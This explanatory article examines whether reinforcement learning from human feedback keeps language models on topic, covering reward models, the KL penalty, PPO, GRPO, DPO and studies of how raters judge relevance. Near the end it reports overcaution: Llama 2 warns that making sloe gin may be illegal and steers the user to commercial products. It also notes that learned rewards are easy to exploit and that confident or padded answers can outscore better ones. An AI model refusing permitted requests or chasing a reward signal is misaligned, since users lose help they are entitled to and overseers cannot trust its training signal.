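# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to keep language models on topic and aligned with people

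## What does staying on topic mean, and why would human feedback help?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Usually a second model then learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the second model. AI companies adopted the method to make models follow instructions and avoid harmful content. It is hard to tell whether RLHF also keeps answers relevant, because developers seldom ask raters about relevance by itself.

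### Continuing text is not answering

During pretraining, developers train a language model on web pages, books and code to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model produces text by repeating this prediction. Pretraining doesn't reward the model for answering questions. If someone types "How often should I water a cactus?", a model fresh from pretraining may well continue with "How much light does a cactus need? Why is my cactus turning yellow?" More questions are a good prediction because questions about cacti often appear in lists on the web, but they don't help the person who asked.

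When OpenAI asked GPT-3, the model it released in 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced four more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed such failures to a mismatch between predicting the next word and doing the task the user wants. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at the pattern of a random webpage.

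The knowledge was often in the model anyway. An article on the history of chatbot training, published by O'Reilly, describes how users got real answers from GPT-3 by first typing a few finished question-and-answer pairs. The trick was brittle, and one stray space after the last "A:" could make the model repeat a single word.

A model can also start correctly and then drift off topic. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a Llama 3.1 model from Meta that had only been pretrained. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it correctly supplied George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Lambert adds that such models have since become more flexible, as developers improved the mix of data.

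### Four ways of being off topic

A response is off topic when all or part of it does not serve the request or the conversation. This definition covers at least four different faults, and the cactus example can illustrate all of them.

- The model answers a different question. The user wants to know how often to water the plant, and the model explains how to repot it. Every sentence may be true and well written.
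- The model pads. It does give a watering interval, but only after a paragraph on the place of succulents in desert ecosystems. Padding means irrelevant sentences added to an answer that otherwise addresses the question.
- The model ignores earlier turns of the conversation. Three messages ago the user mentioned that the cactus stands in an unheated room in January, and the model now recommends a summer schedule.
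- The model answers a request outside the subject its operator allows. A garden centre runs the chatbot, and its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives before the user writes) restricts it to plants. A user asks for help with a tax return and gets it.

In the tax case, unlike the others, the answer does what the user asked but not what the operator wanted.

The four also differ in what a rater has to see. A rater can spot a swapped question or a padded reply from the prompt and the answer alone. To catch the forgotten cold room, the rater must read the whole conversation, and to catch the tax return, the garden centre's instructions as well. If developers don't show raters the full conversation and the instructions, the raters' judgements can hardly take them into account.

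### What "aligned" means in this literature

In wider debates about AI, "alignment" can refer to whether very capable systems would pursue goals that people endorse. Work on RLHF mostly uses the word in a more ordinary sense. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats these three criteria as widely adopted, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts them among the most prominent frameworks for assistants.

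Relevance is part of being "helpful". For Askell and colleagues, a helpful assistant clearly attempts the task or question, unless that would be harmful, and does so as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks relevant follow-up questions when it needs more information. Repotting advice doesn't attempt to answer the question, and the mention of desert ecosystems makes the answer less concise. The garden centre's rule fits this definition less well because it serves the operator rather than the person asking, though Askell and colleagues do say that whoever deploys an AI has to take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

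None of this gives raters a test for relevance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. One crowdworker could therefore reward background information that another would consider padding.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted models to act on the user's intention, including the parts the user leaves unstated. But their raters had not written the prompts and had to infer the intention from the text. A rater who misreads a question will prefer an answer to the wrong question. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences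 of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not with "human values" in general.

### The three stages

The InstructGPT paper also established what became the classic recipe. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good answers to a collection of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. According to Lambert, this stage teaches a model the question-and-answer format, so it should remove much of the habit of answering questions with more questions before anyone compares the model's answers.

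Next, the developers collect comparisons by having raters rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt by preference. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine answers at a time. Any two answers in a ranking form a preference pair, one chosen and one rejected. The developers use many of these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that stands in for the rater's judgment.

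The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. No rater has to read these answers, which makes the method affordable but also risky, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy. Developers can then gather new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the last two stages.

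This took little human work. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. They used about 13,000 prompts for the written answers, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

### Why compare answers instead of defining a good one?

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, such as the score in a video game. Relevance is hard to calculate. Counting the words that an answer shares with its question is a poor measure. For the question "How often should I water a cactus?", the reply "How much light does a cactus need?" would score higher than "Every two or three weeks", which answers the question but shares no words with it.

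Researchers met the same difficulty in summarisation, where the standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts overlaps with a human-written summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, cite repeated criticism that ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly. They found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on a learned reward to summaries from one trained on ROUGE.

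Training a model to imitate good examples avoids the formula but has other weaknesses. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation training doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every example, including the bad ones. Presumably it also does little to discourage an off-topic paragraph whose sentences resemble those in the examples.

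People find it easier to compare outputs than to demonstrate the desired behaviour or score each output. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was aimed at tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores in early trials, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in experiments on synthetic tasks.

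Judging texts is still not easy, though. When the researchers on that project chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. If both answers about the cactus are padded, one still wins. If the concise answer wins, the label does not record whether the rater valued its concision, tone or accuracy. The reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other pairs, and it may learn the wrong feature.

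### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Before the method was applied to language, researchers used human ratings to train simple systems. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, then scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody had a good formula for scoring.

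Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2019, using a version of GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred the results to the original model's 86% of the time. The raters judged only style in these tasks. To keep the text coherent and on topic, the researchers relied on the KL penalty, which discouraged the model from departing from the original, rather than on human judgement. Their summarisers, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the source but learned to skip irrelevant preamble.

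A year later Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their raters and collected some 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the output of a fairly small model trained on this feedback to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone. For their larger feedback-trained model, longer summaries accounted for about a third of the gap between human feedback and imitation.

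In early 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to any prompt from OpenAI's customers, and raters clearly preferred its outputs to GPT-3's. In November of that year, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same kind of pipeline on a newer model. Models trained this way mostly answered a question instead of responding with a list of further questions, but OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose".

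### What has joined the human raters since

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early use of AI feedback, Anthropic's researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used an AI's judgements for harmlessness. People therefore still judged relevance, as part of helpfulness.

Automatically checked rewards came next, for tasks where a program can verify the result by comparing a final answer in mathematics or running tests on code. According to Lambert, they came to dominate published training recipes in 2025, and attention shifted in 2026 to training agents that work over many steps. These checks remove the guesswork of a learned reward, but a check that covers only the final answer doesn't penalize off-topic text before it.

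Rubrics cover some of the ground in between. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The most detailed criteria are yes-or-no questions. For the cactus, these might be whether the answer gives an interval, whether it allows for the cold room, and whether it contains anything unrelated to watering. A rubric reward is a score computed from such a list. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatically checked reward as a special case, a rubric with a single criterion. A rubric can make relevance an explicit criterion, whereas a preference pair leaves it implicit, but someone has to write that criterion.

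Developers also combine these signals in one reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes rubrics for judging long research reports. Its reward has three parts. One comes directly from human comparisons of reports and depends on whether the rubric ranks the preferred report above the rejected one. The other two are an AI judge's assessment of the rubric and a format check that deducts a point if the rubric is malformed.

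Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown. Lambert also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

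## How do comparisons between answers change what a model says?

The reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows it both use short formulas, and a small example shows where answers can lose relevance.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

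P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of half a point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.62, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. The formula never predicts a choice with certainty, which suits the data, since the raters in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

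To build the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair they then compute a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer three points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.05. If it scores the chosen answer three points below, the loss is 3.05. The loss is much smaller when the chosen answer is only slightly behind.

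A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together during training, which also meant the reward model had to process each answer only once.

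The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. The reward model gets direct evidence that repotting advice is a bad reply to a question about watering only if some pairs contain an on-topic answer and an off-topic one, and labelers prefer the on-topic answer. If both answers in every pair address the question, the reward model may learn about tone, accuracy or length, but it learns little about relevance.

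### The best policy for a given reward

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The average is over the prompts and the policy's own answers. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, then averages over the policy's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

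The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can judge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also preserves variety, because without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of "reference probability × exp(reward / β)" over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the ideal policy does too, whatever the reward. The model must therefore already be able to produce on-topic answers before RLHF can make them more likely, and supervised fine-tuning helps with that.

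### Three answers about a cactus

Suppose the reference model can reply to "How often should I water a cactus?" in only three ways. It can give the interval, give the interval after a paragraph on desert ecosystems, or explain how to repot the plant. The last column of the table shows what happens if the reward model wrongly gives the repotting advice 2.5 points instead of −1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 | β = 1, off-topic answer wrongly scored 2.5 |
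|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 0.5 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Off topic | 0.2 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.33 |

With correct scores and β = 1, the probability of the off-topic answer falls almost to zero. The probability of the padded answer falls only from 0.30 to 0.26, because the reward model scores it half a point below the best answer.

The policy doesn't move entirely to the best answer because going all the way would add more penalty than reward. Giving the on-topic answer every time would score 1.31, a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 0.69. Staying with the reference model would score 1.25, with no penalty. The mixture in the table scores 1.63. Halving β halves the penalty for the same shift, so the probability of the on-topic answer rises further, to 0.82.

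With the wrong score, the probability of the off-topic answer rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Halving β now raises it further, to 0.47, making the off-topic answer the most likely of the three. This happens because a weaker penalty increases the effect of the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones.

RLHF can pass on relevance only to the extent that the reward model scores it, because nothing else in the objective refers to the question. The KL penalty may help indirectly if the reference model is mostly on topic, but it penalizes changes that make answers more relevant as much as changes that make them less relevant.

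The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because halving β has the same effect on the solution as doubling every score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes experiments with β = 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for larger reward models, which are harder to overoptimise against. On the scale of the cactus example, with β = 0.05, a half-point lead would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by about 22,000.

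### PPO: sample, score, adjust

Nobody can apply the exact solution directly to a real language model, because Z is a sum over all possible answers of every length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens alone. Training algorithms therefore work with samples.

Early RLHF usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For a language model, one round of PPO goes roughly as follows.

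1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. The training program records how probable each token was at that moment.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program deducts the KL penalty token by token.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. The program compares this estimate with the rewards that actually followed. The difference is called the advantage, and it is positive if things went better than expected.
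4. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, often in several updates on the same answers.
5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

Repeated updates on old answers can push the policy too far. PPO limits this by maximising the following quantity for each token, where A is the advantage and "ratio" is the token's new probability divided by its recorded one:

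the smaller of ratio × A and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The clip function holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, once a good token has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version without any limit averaged −0.39. Clipping restrains the policy within a round, and the KL penalty restrains it over the whole run because the reference model stays fixed.

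In the cactus example, the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so there is no penalty yet and the average reward is 1.25. The on-topic answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75, the padded one 0.25 and the off-topic one −2.25. The padded answer is above average at first only because the off-topic repotting advice lowers the average. It falls below average as the on-topic answer becomes more common.

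Training stops pushing the answers' probabilities up or down at the exact solution. With β = 1, a penalty for becoming more likely then takes 0.37 from the on-topic answer's 2 points, which leaves 1.63. The off-topic answer has become so rare that its penalty is negative, which adds 2.63 points and also brings it to 1.63. The padded answer ends at 1.63 too, so no answer scores better than expected. Real training only approximates this solution because it uses a limited sample of answers and a limited number of rounds.

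### GRPO: compare answers with one another

PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because the reward model usually gives a score only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model.

In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and the reward model scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are). GRPO then uses the same clipped update as PPO, but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of deducting it from the reward. Lambert notes that GRPO often needs far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's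 advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

Suppose a group contains two on-topic answers about the cactus, one padded answer and one off-topic answer, with the rewards from the table. The advantages are about 0.70 for each on-topic answer, 0.30 for the padded one and −1.71 for the off-topic one, so GRPO makes the padded answer more likely. In a group of two on-topic and two padded answers, each on-topic answer has an advantage of 1 and each padded one has −1. GRPO therefore does little to discourage padding until the policy has mostly stopped making worse mistakes.

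In the standard version, every token in an answer also receives the same advantage. If a padded answer scores above its group's average, the update reinforces the sentences about deserts as much as the watering interval. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step of a mathematical solution separately. A similar method could in principle single out an irrelevant paragraph, provided the reward model gives that paragraph a low score.

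Because of the division by the standard deviation, a half-point lead in the second group produced advantages as large as a ten-point lead would have. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dropped the division when they trained a model to search the web, because dividing magnified small grading errors. In a comparison that changed only this setting, scores on held-out questions over the course of training ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

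GRPO reaches a somewhat different solution from the classic objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the standard algorithm replaces the exponential factor with a different function, partly because its penalty behaves like a KL divergence measured in the opposite direction. Applying their equation for very large groups to the cactus example with β = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.77, 0.19 and 0.03. The off-topic answer is still rare but more than twice as likely as under the classic solution. Vojnovic and Yun also show that subtracting the average without dividing, together with a corrected penalty, restores a solution of the classic kind.

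### DPO: train on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither sampling during training nor a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution in reverse. If the reward determines the best policy, then the best policy also reveals the reward:

reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out. This leaves each answer with an implicit score of β × log(policy probability / reference probability). In the cactus solution with β = 1, the implicit scores are 0.37, −0.13 and −2.63. The gaps between them are 0.5 and 2.5, the same as in the original rewards.

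DPO puts these implicit scores into the reward-model loss and trains the policy directly on that loss. For each preference pair, the program computes how likely each answer is under the policy and under the reference model. At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so every implicit score is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The updates are strongest for pairs that the implicit scores rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

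In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO and matched or beat existing methods on quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models, mention reports that simpler direct methods work better in many cases.

DPO's drawback for relevance is that it learns from a fixed set of answers, which the current policy may not have generated. If the policy often drifts into repotting advice but no rejected answer in the data does, nothing in the loss directly discourages the drift. PPO and GRPO score the policy's current answers, but their reward model may have been trained on pairs with the same gap.

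### A current recipe

Rufus-Air, published in September 2026, describes how these methods are combined in practice. Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages. They began with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and several kinds of agent work. They put RLHF last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and they wanted to train the model on it as briefly as possible.

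They included this stage for two reasons. Answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. The aim was concise, helpful and harmless answers, although the reward had no separate criterion for padding.

The "human feedback" in this stage is indirect. Chang and colleagues took their prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations with human preference labels collected by Anthropic. They removed examples with empty or otherwise degenerate responses, kept 75,815 prompts and ignored the labels during training. Instead, an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the policy's new answers. In each round, the policy wrote five answers to each of 768 prompts, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. The researchers preferred GRPO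 to DPO because it applies the reward to the policy's own answers.

The choice of prompts mattered a good deal. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. HelpSteer3, a more varied set, contained prompts that the reward model could not score reliably. During training on it, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints or agent tasks were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not detect whether an answer met the requirements.

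Tests of the reward model fit this pattern. Malik and colleagues found that, given four answers, it picked the on-topic one 96.4% of the time but the one that followed a precise instruction only 50% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on either test.

Chang and colleagues added a linear length penalty to discourage long answers. It lowers the score of an over-long answer if that score is positive and leaves negative scores unchanged. The penalty discourages padding that makes an answer too long, but it treats irrelevant and necessary paragraphs alike and doesn't affect a short answer to the wrong question.

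Chang and colleagues tested the model before and after RLHF on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended requests. An AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. The score rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the "hard prompt" part and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The creative writing score was still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, which its original developers trained from the same base model. Chang and colleagues also monitored instruction following and competition mathematics, where scores changed by at most 1.3 points.

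These are gains in overall preference. Better relevance may have contributed, since an answer to the wrong question would probably lose most comparisons, but so may better style, accuracy or concision. The recipe includes no before-and-after measurement of off-topic answers that would separate the effect of relevance from the others.

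## What do raters count as off topic, and do models trained on their judgements improve?

What a reward model learns about relevance depends on the questions that raters answer, and these differ a good deal between projects.

### How researchers ask about relevance

According to Ouyang and colleagues' instructions for their final evaluations, a helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if the user put it badly. It doesn't ramble, repeat the question or assume context that nobody gave. It asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. In borderline cases, raters had to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

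The raters first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and filled in yes-or-no boxes. One box recorded whether the answer failed to follow the correct instruction or task, and another whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The rest covered invented facts, explicit constraints such as a length limit, and harmful or opinionated content. No box covered irrelevant material. If a user asked how often to water a cactus, advice on repotting it would presumably count as the wrong task, but a watering interval followed by a paragraph on deserts would probably pass every check.

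Raters then ranked the answers, and only these rankings were used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to tie answers of similar quality, and dropped the tied pairs from training. If a rater tied two answers because a stray sentence seemed too minor to separate them, the reward model was not trained on that pair.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) asked raters narrower questions about the Google chatbot of that name. Raters read a conversation and decided whether the last reply made sense. A reply failed if it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, and raters had to fail it when in doubt. We therefore can't tell from a "no" whether the reply was off topic or simply false.

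Judging replies only on sensibleness would favour evasive chatbots. A program that says "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scores 70%. Raters therefore also judged whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", a reply about Roger Federer is specific, but "That's nice" is not, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. Five people judged each reply, and it needed three votes to pass.

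In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people chatted with several models and rated their replies. They rated TextDavinci, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, as the most sensible, but Davinci, a GPT-3 model without that tuning, as the most specific to what they had said.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions and can search the web. The helpfulness rules include answering the user's question and staying on topic, but the researchers combined them with an overall choice of the best reply. Raters also judged whether each reply was "plausible", meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true, so this label mixes relevance with truth, as LaMDA's sensibleness does.

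Glaese and colleagues also used a simple method to train their reward model to judge relevance. They added a reply picked at random from elsewhere in the data to every comparison. Such a reply hardly ever fits the conversation, so the reward model learns to score off-topic answers lower even when all the real candidates address the question. The random replies are easy to reject, though, and probably teach the model little about padding.

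Raters on the Sparrow project could also flag comparisons in which every reply was poor, information that ordinary comparisons lack. The researchers then trained the reward model to give those replies negative scores.

The most explicit instruction about relevance was written for an AI judge. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to compare the answers of finished models. GPT-4 was told that a helpful response "should directly address the human questions without going off-topic". Detail counted as helpful only if it stayed on the question, and a good reply would help a user end the conversation if they wanted to. GPT-4 gave one verdict covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results don't show how often relevance decided a comparison.

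In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked raters to mark whether each response went off topic or included information irrelevant to the request. This covers both answering a different question and padding. It was one of ten error types, based partly on a study in which Fangyuan Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers and experts to justify their ratings. Hosking and colleagues doubt that such explanations fully reveal people's biases, so they also tested how raters behaved.

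| Scheme | Question that touches on relevance | Is relevance labelled separately? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Which answer is best? Does it fail to follow the correct task? | No | Rankings for training, boxes for evaluation |
| Thoppilan and colleagues (LaMDA) | Does the reply make sense in context? Is it specific? | Partly, since "makes sense" also covers logic and truth | Training and evaluation |
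| Glaese and colleagues (Sparrow) | Which reply is best? Is it plausible? | No, although staying on topic is a written rule | Training and evaluation |
| Wang and colleagues | Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | No, although the instructions mention it | Evaluation by GPT-4 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Does the response go off topic or include irrelevant information? | Yes | Study of human raters |

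### Raters notice a swapped question

Hosking and colleagues collected answers to three kinds of request: summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to questions. Four models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were human-written texts from the original datasets. To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes replaced one answer in a pair with an answer the same model had given to a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time.

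The raters rightly marked the mismatched answers down for relevance, but also for factual errors and self-contradiction, neither of which depends on the prompt. The instructions had warned them about this and explained that a correct but irrelevant statement should pass on factuality. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their individual judgements. Even a separate label for relevance may therefore partly reflect a general dislike of the answer.

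Ordinary off-topic answers were much less common. Raters found irrelevant content in 2% to 7% of answers, depending on the model. They also found it in 6% of the human-written texts, so a rate of a few per cent does not necessarily mean that a model has a particular problem.

Raters may also miss subtler cases. In a second experiment, crowdworkers marked 6.3% of answers written in the models' normal style as irrelevant in some way, while the researchers marked 10.2% of a smaller sample. That sample contained only about 60 answers in this style, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

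### Agreement depends on the answers

On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between raters in the first experiment ranged from 0.64 for factual errors, which take research to check, to 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to see. Agreement on relevance fell between the two.

Raters agree less on overall preferences. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, which is fairly typical. A second group, which Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test, agreed 77% of the time. For Anthropic's public preference data, Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

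To find doubtful labels in the Anthropic data, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs in different orders, then averaged the models' score differences between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average. They then had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Its labels matched the human ones in 96% of the 500 pairs where the chosen answer had the largest average lead, but in only 16% of the 500 where the rejected answer did.

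Many of these labels were probably mistakes. When the researchers reversed the most doubtful ones, the resulting reward model predicted preferences in held-out data better. In other pairs, the two answers differed little. For example, when a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, both answers included a question about what kind of running or programme the user had in mind.

In the evaluation of their finished models, by contrast, human raters agreed with one another 93% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 91% of the time. This suggests that agreement varies, probably with how different the answers are and how clearly the researchers describe the task.

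### Confident and long answers can still win

A rater who notices an irrelevant passage may still prefer the answer that contains it. To find out which errors affect overall ratings, Hosking and colleagues had one group of people mark errors and another group score the same answers from 1 to 5 by any criteria they liked. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Irrelevance also lowered it, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had surprisingly little effect.

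The second experiment tested the influence of style by using hidden instructions to make five models write in a cautious, assertive, simple or complex way. When the models wrote assertively, crowdworkers found factual errors in 2% of the answers, while the researchers, who checked a sample carefully, found them in 25%. For cautious answers the figures were 7% and 13%. A confident tone evidently made crowdworkers less likely to spot mistakes.

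Judgements of relevance were more reliable. Neither an answer's assertiveness nor its complexity significantly affected how often crowdworkers marked it as irrelevant. This may be because a rater can check relevance just by reading the prompt and the answer.

However, more assertive and more complex answers tended to get higher overall scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.53 respectively (1 would be a perfect match). It is unclear whether style raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. If a confident tone does raise scores, a confident answer that drifts off topic could outscore a hesitant one that stays on topic.

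Raters in the experiment found irrelevant content in 20% of the answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, compared with 3% to 10% for the other four models. Yet its average overall score was 3.52, slightly higher than the 3.39 of a model with irrelevant content in 5% of its answers. A reward model trained on such scores would penalize irrelevant content only slightly.

These figures don't show that RLHF made Llama 2 less relevant, because the models also differed in size and in their other training. Some of the irrelevant content was excessive caution. When asked how to make sloe gin, Llama 2 warned that this might be illegal and recommended commercial alternatives. The instruction to write cautiously also led to many refusals, which raters tended to count as irrelevant.

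Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. A model can therefore gain from padding its answers, as long as the extra sentences add something new.

Changing the rating task may help. When people checked an answer for specific errors before giving it an overall score, their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the scores of people who gave only an overall score. The researchers treat this as a bias, but a developer could use it deliberately. If raters had to record whether each answer was relevant before choosing the better one, their choice would probably depend more on relevance.

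### Whose judgements these are

Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly for how closely they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room, so the contractors' idea of a relevant answer came partly from the researchers.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Nearly all the prompts were in English.

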